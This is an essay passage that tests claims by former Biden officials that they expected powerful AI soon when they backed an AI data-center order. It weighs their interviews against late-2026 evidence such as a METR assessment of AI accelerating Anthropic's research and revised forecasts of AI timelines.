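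Klein pressed Buchanan on why the administration had done so little about jobs if it expected such an upheaval. Buchanan answered that officials had talked to economists, but that any serious action would have required Congress, so it was "more of an intellectual exercise than it was a policy exercise." That is a fair reason for not passing a law, but it doesn't really explain the lack of a plan. If the whole White House had expected AI to do most office work by 2028, its economists would probably have left detailed proposals, and Buchanan didn't mention any. The belief was probably strongest among the few people who worked on AI full time.

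People also chose whether to give interviews. Klein said that Buchanan had contacted him, and that other former White House officials had been calling to tell him AGI was close. An official who saw the order mainly as a way to get geothermal plants built had no such reason to call a journalist. Later interviews therefore probably overrepresent the people who expected AGI soonest.

The forecast was controversial at the time. Within days of the episode, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, wrote in *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI* that Klein had declared "with too much certainty" that AGI was imminent. Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal when it came. As Sullivan had said, officials could have found well-known experts to support almost any timeline.

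Della Rocca was more cautious than Buchanan. The condition he attached to his forecast in the ChinaTalk interview, "assuming the current paradigm of AI training continues," concerns how companies train models, not what the models will be able to do. When the host, Jordan Schneider, said "we'll have AGI by then," meaning within about four years, the conversation moved straight to sources of electricity. Della Rocca could have made the same case for the order if he thought AGI was twenty years away, as long as the best models kept needing more power.

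Aaron Bartnick, who worked on the order at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also described the administration's thinking without mentioning a date for powerful AI. In August 2025 he told the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange that every administration has to balance supporting American companies against keeping dangerous technology away from adversaries. He said Biden subsidized chipmaking and otherwise relied mostly on regulation, "while trusting US companies to outcompete their rivals." Comparing Biden's policies with Trump's new AI plan, he was surprised by how much had stayed the same, apart from policy on exports and allies. Ashley Finan, a nuclear engineer on the same panel, thought the main difference in energy policy was that Trump's plan paid less attention to the environment.

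That comparison helps a little in testing the industry explanation. Trump's officials removed the climate aims and kept the offer of land, so the two could be separated, and climate policy wasn't the only possible reason for Biden's order. But the comparison doesn't show that Biden's officials would have issued the order without those aims.

Sullivan returned to the question in a 2025 interview, more than six months after leaving office. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, host Nathan Labenz asked him how "AGI pilled" he was, meaning how strongly he believed that powerful AI was coming soon. Sullivan said its arrival in the next couple of years was "a distinct possibility" that he had taken very seriously as national security adviser. But he didn't think it was inevitable, or certain to happen by 2027, 2028 or even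 2030, because, as he had said in his speech, very smart people disagreed.

He called this a "planning assumption," a phrase that separates what officials prepared for from what they thought would happen. A city can plan for a flood that has a 1 percent chance in any year. Sullivan evidently put the odds much higher, but he didn't give a number. He also told The Cognitive Revolution that he had a hard time with abstractions such as AI improving itself until there was "a nation of geniuses in a data center," and preferred to think about concrete risks such as cyberattacks and lost jobs. He doesn't seem to have built his policy around a particular year.

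Sullivan's account hardly changed between October 2024 and the second half of 2025, although by then he had no policy to defend and short timelines had become more fashionable in Washington. This makes it more likely that he meant what he said in office. He also had less financial reason to exaggerate than Chhabra, who went to work for Anthropic, or Buchanan, who has advised it. Sullivan told Axios that he wanted to work on AI in the private sector, but he went to Harvard and was still teaching there in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). By then he estimated the American lead over China in AI at about six months.

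The testimony supports different explanations for different people. Buchanan expected something close to powerful AI within a few years, while Sullivan wanted to guard against a possibility he took very seriously. Della Rocca's argument depended only on compute continuing to grow. The officials in charge of climate and economic policy have said much less about their timelines, but they had their own reasons to support the order.

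### The evidence from late 2026

Buchanan's forecast looks much better now than when he made it. Some of the strongest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

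METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that help from AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the speedup. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Lorica notes, however, that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. It is also unclear how far the result applies to work without clear right answers. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

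Five days later, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines, largely because of METR's findings. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), every author predicts that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would rather keep it than a team of the world's best human researchers. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will meet a higher standard than powerful AI before 2028, surpassing top experts at virtually all tasks.

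If they are right, the lead-time problem was real, because the most important systems would appear while companies were still building on the federal sites, even on Biden's schedule. Developers would train those systems in data centers they have already built on private land.

None of this shows what officials believed in January 2025. METR would have found the same thing at Anthropic in 2026 whether Sullivan had been certain, unsure or indifferent, so its finding doesn't make any of those explanations more or less likely. Similarly, a house fire shows that the owner was right to have insurance, but not that they expected a fire.

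Later events could still matter indirectly if signs of them were already visible in 2024, as Buchanan says they were. But much of the acceleration came after the order. METR's baseline for normal progress runs from March 2024 to October 2025, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Biden signed both the October 2024 memorandum and the January 2025 order during that slower period, and his officials left office nine months before it ended.

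Full-time forecasters with far more data didn't foresee it either. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August 2026 he gave only even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and he was the most bullish of the group. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that his model then gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress as much as it apparently had by November. If specialists could be that surprised within three months, officials in 2024 couldn't have had good grounds for certainty, even if they felt certain.

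Hindsight also affects the testimony. Now that short timelines look right, former officials benefit from saying they expected powerful AI all along, and may sincerely remember it that way. Sullivan's October 2024 speech doesn't have this problem, because he gave it before anyone knew how 2026 would turn out.
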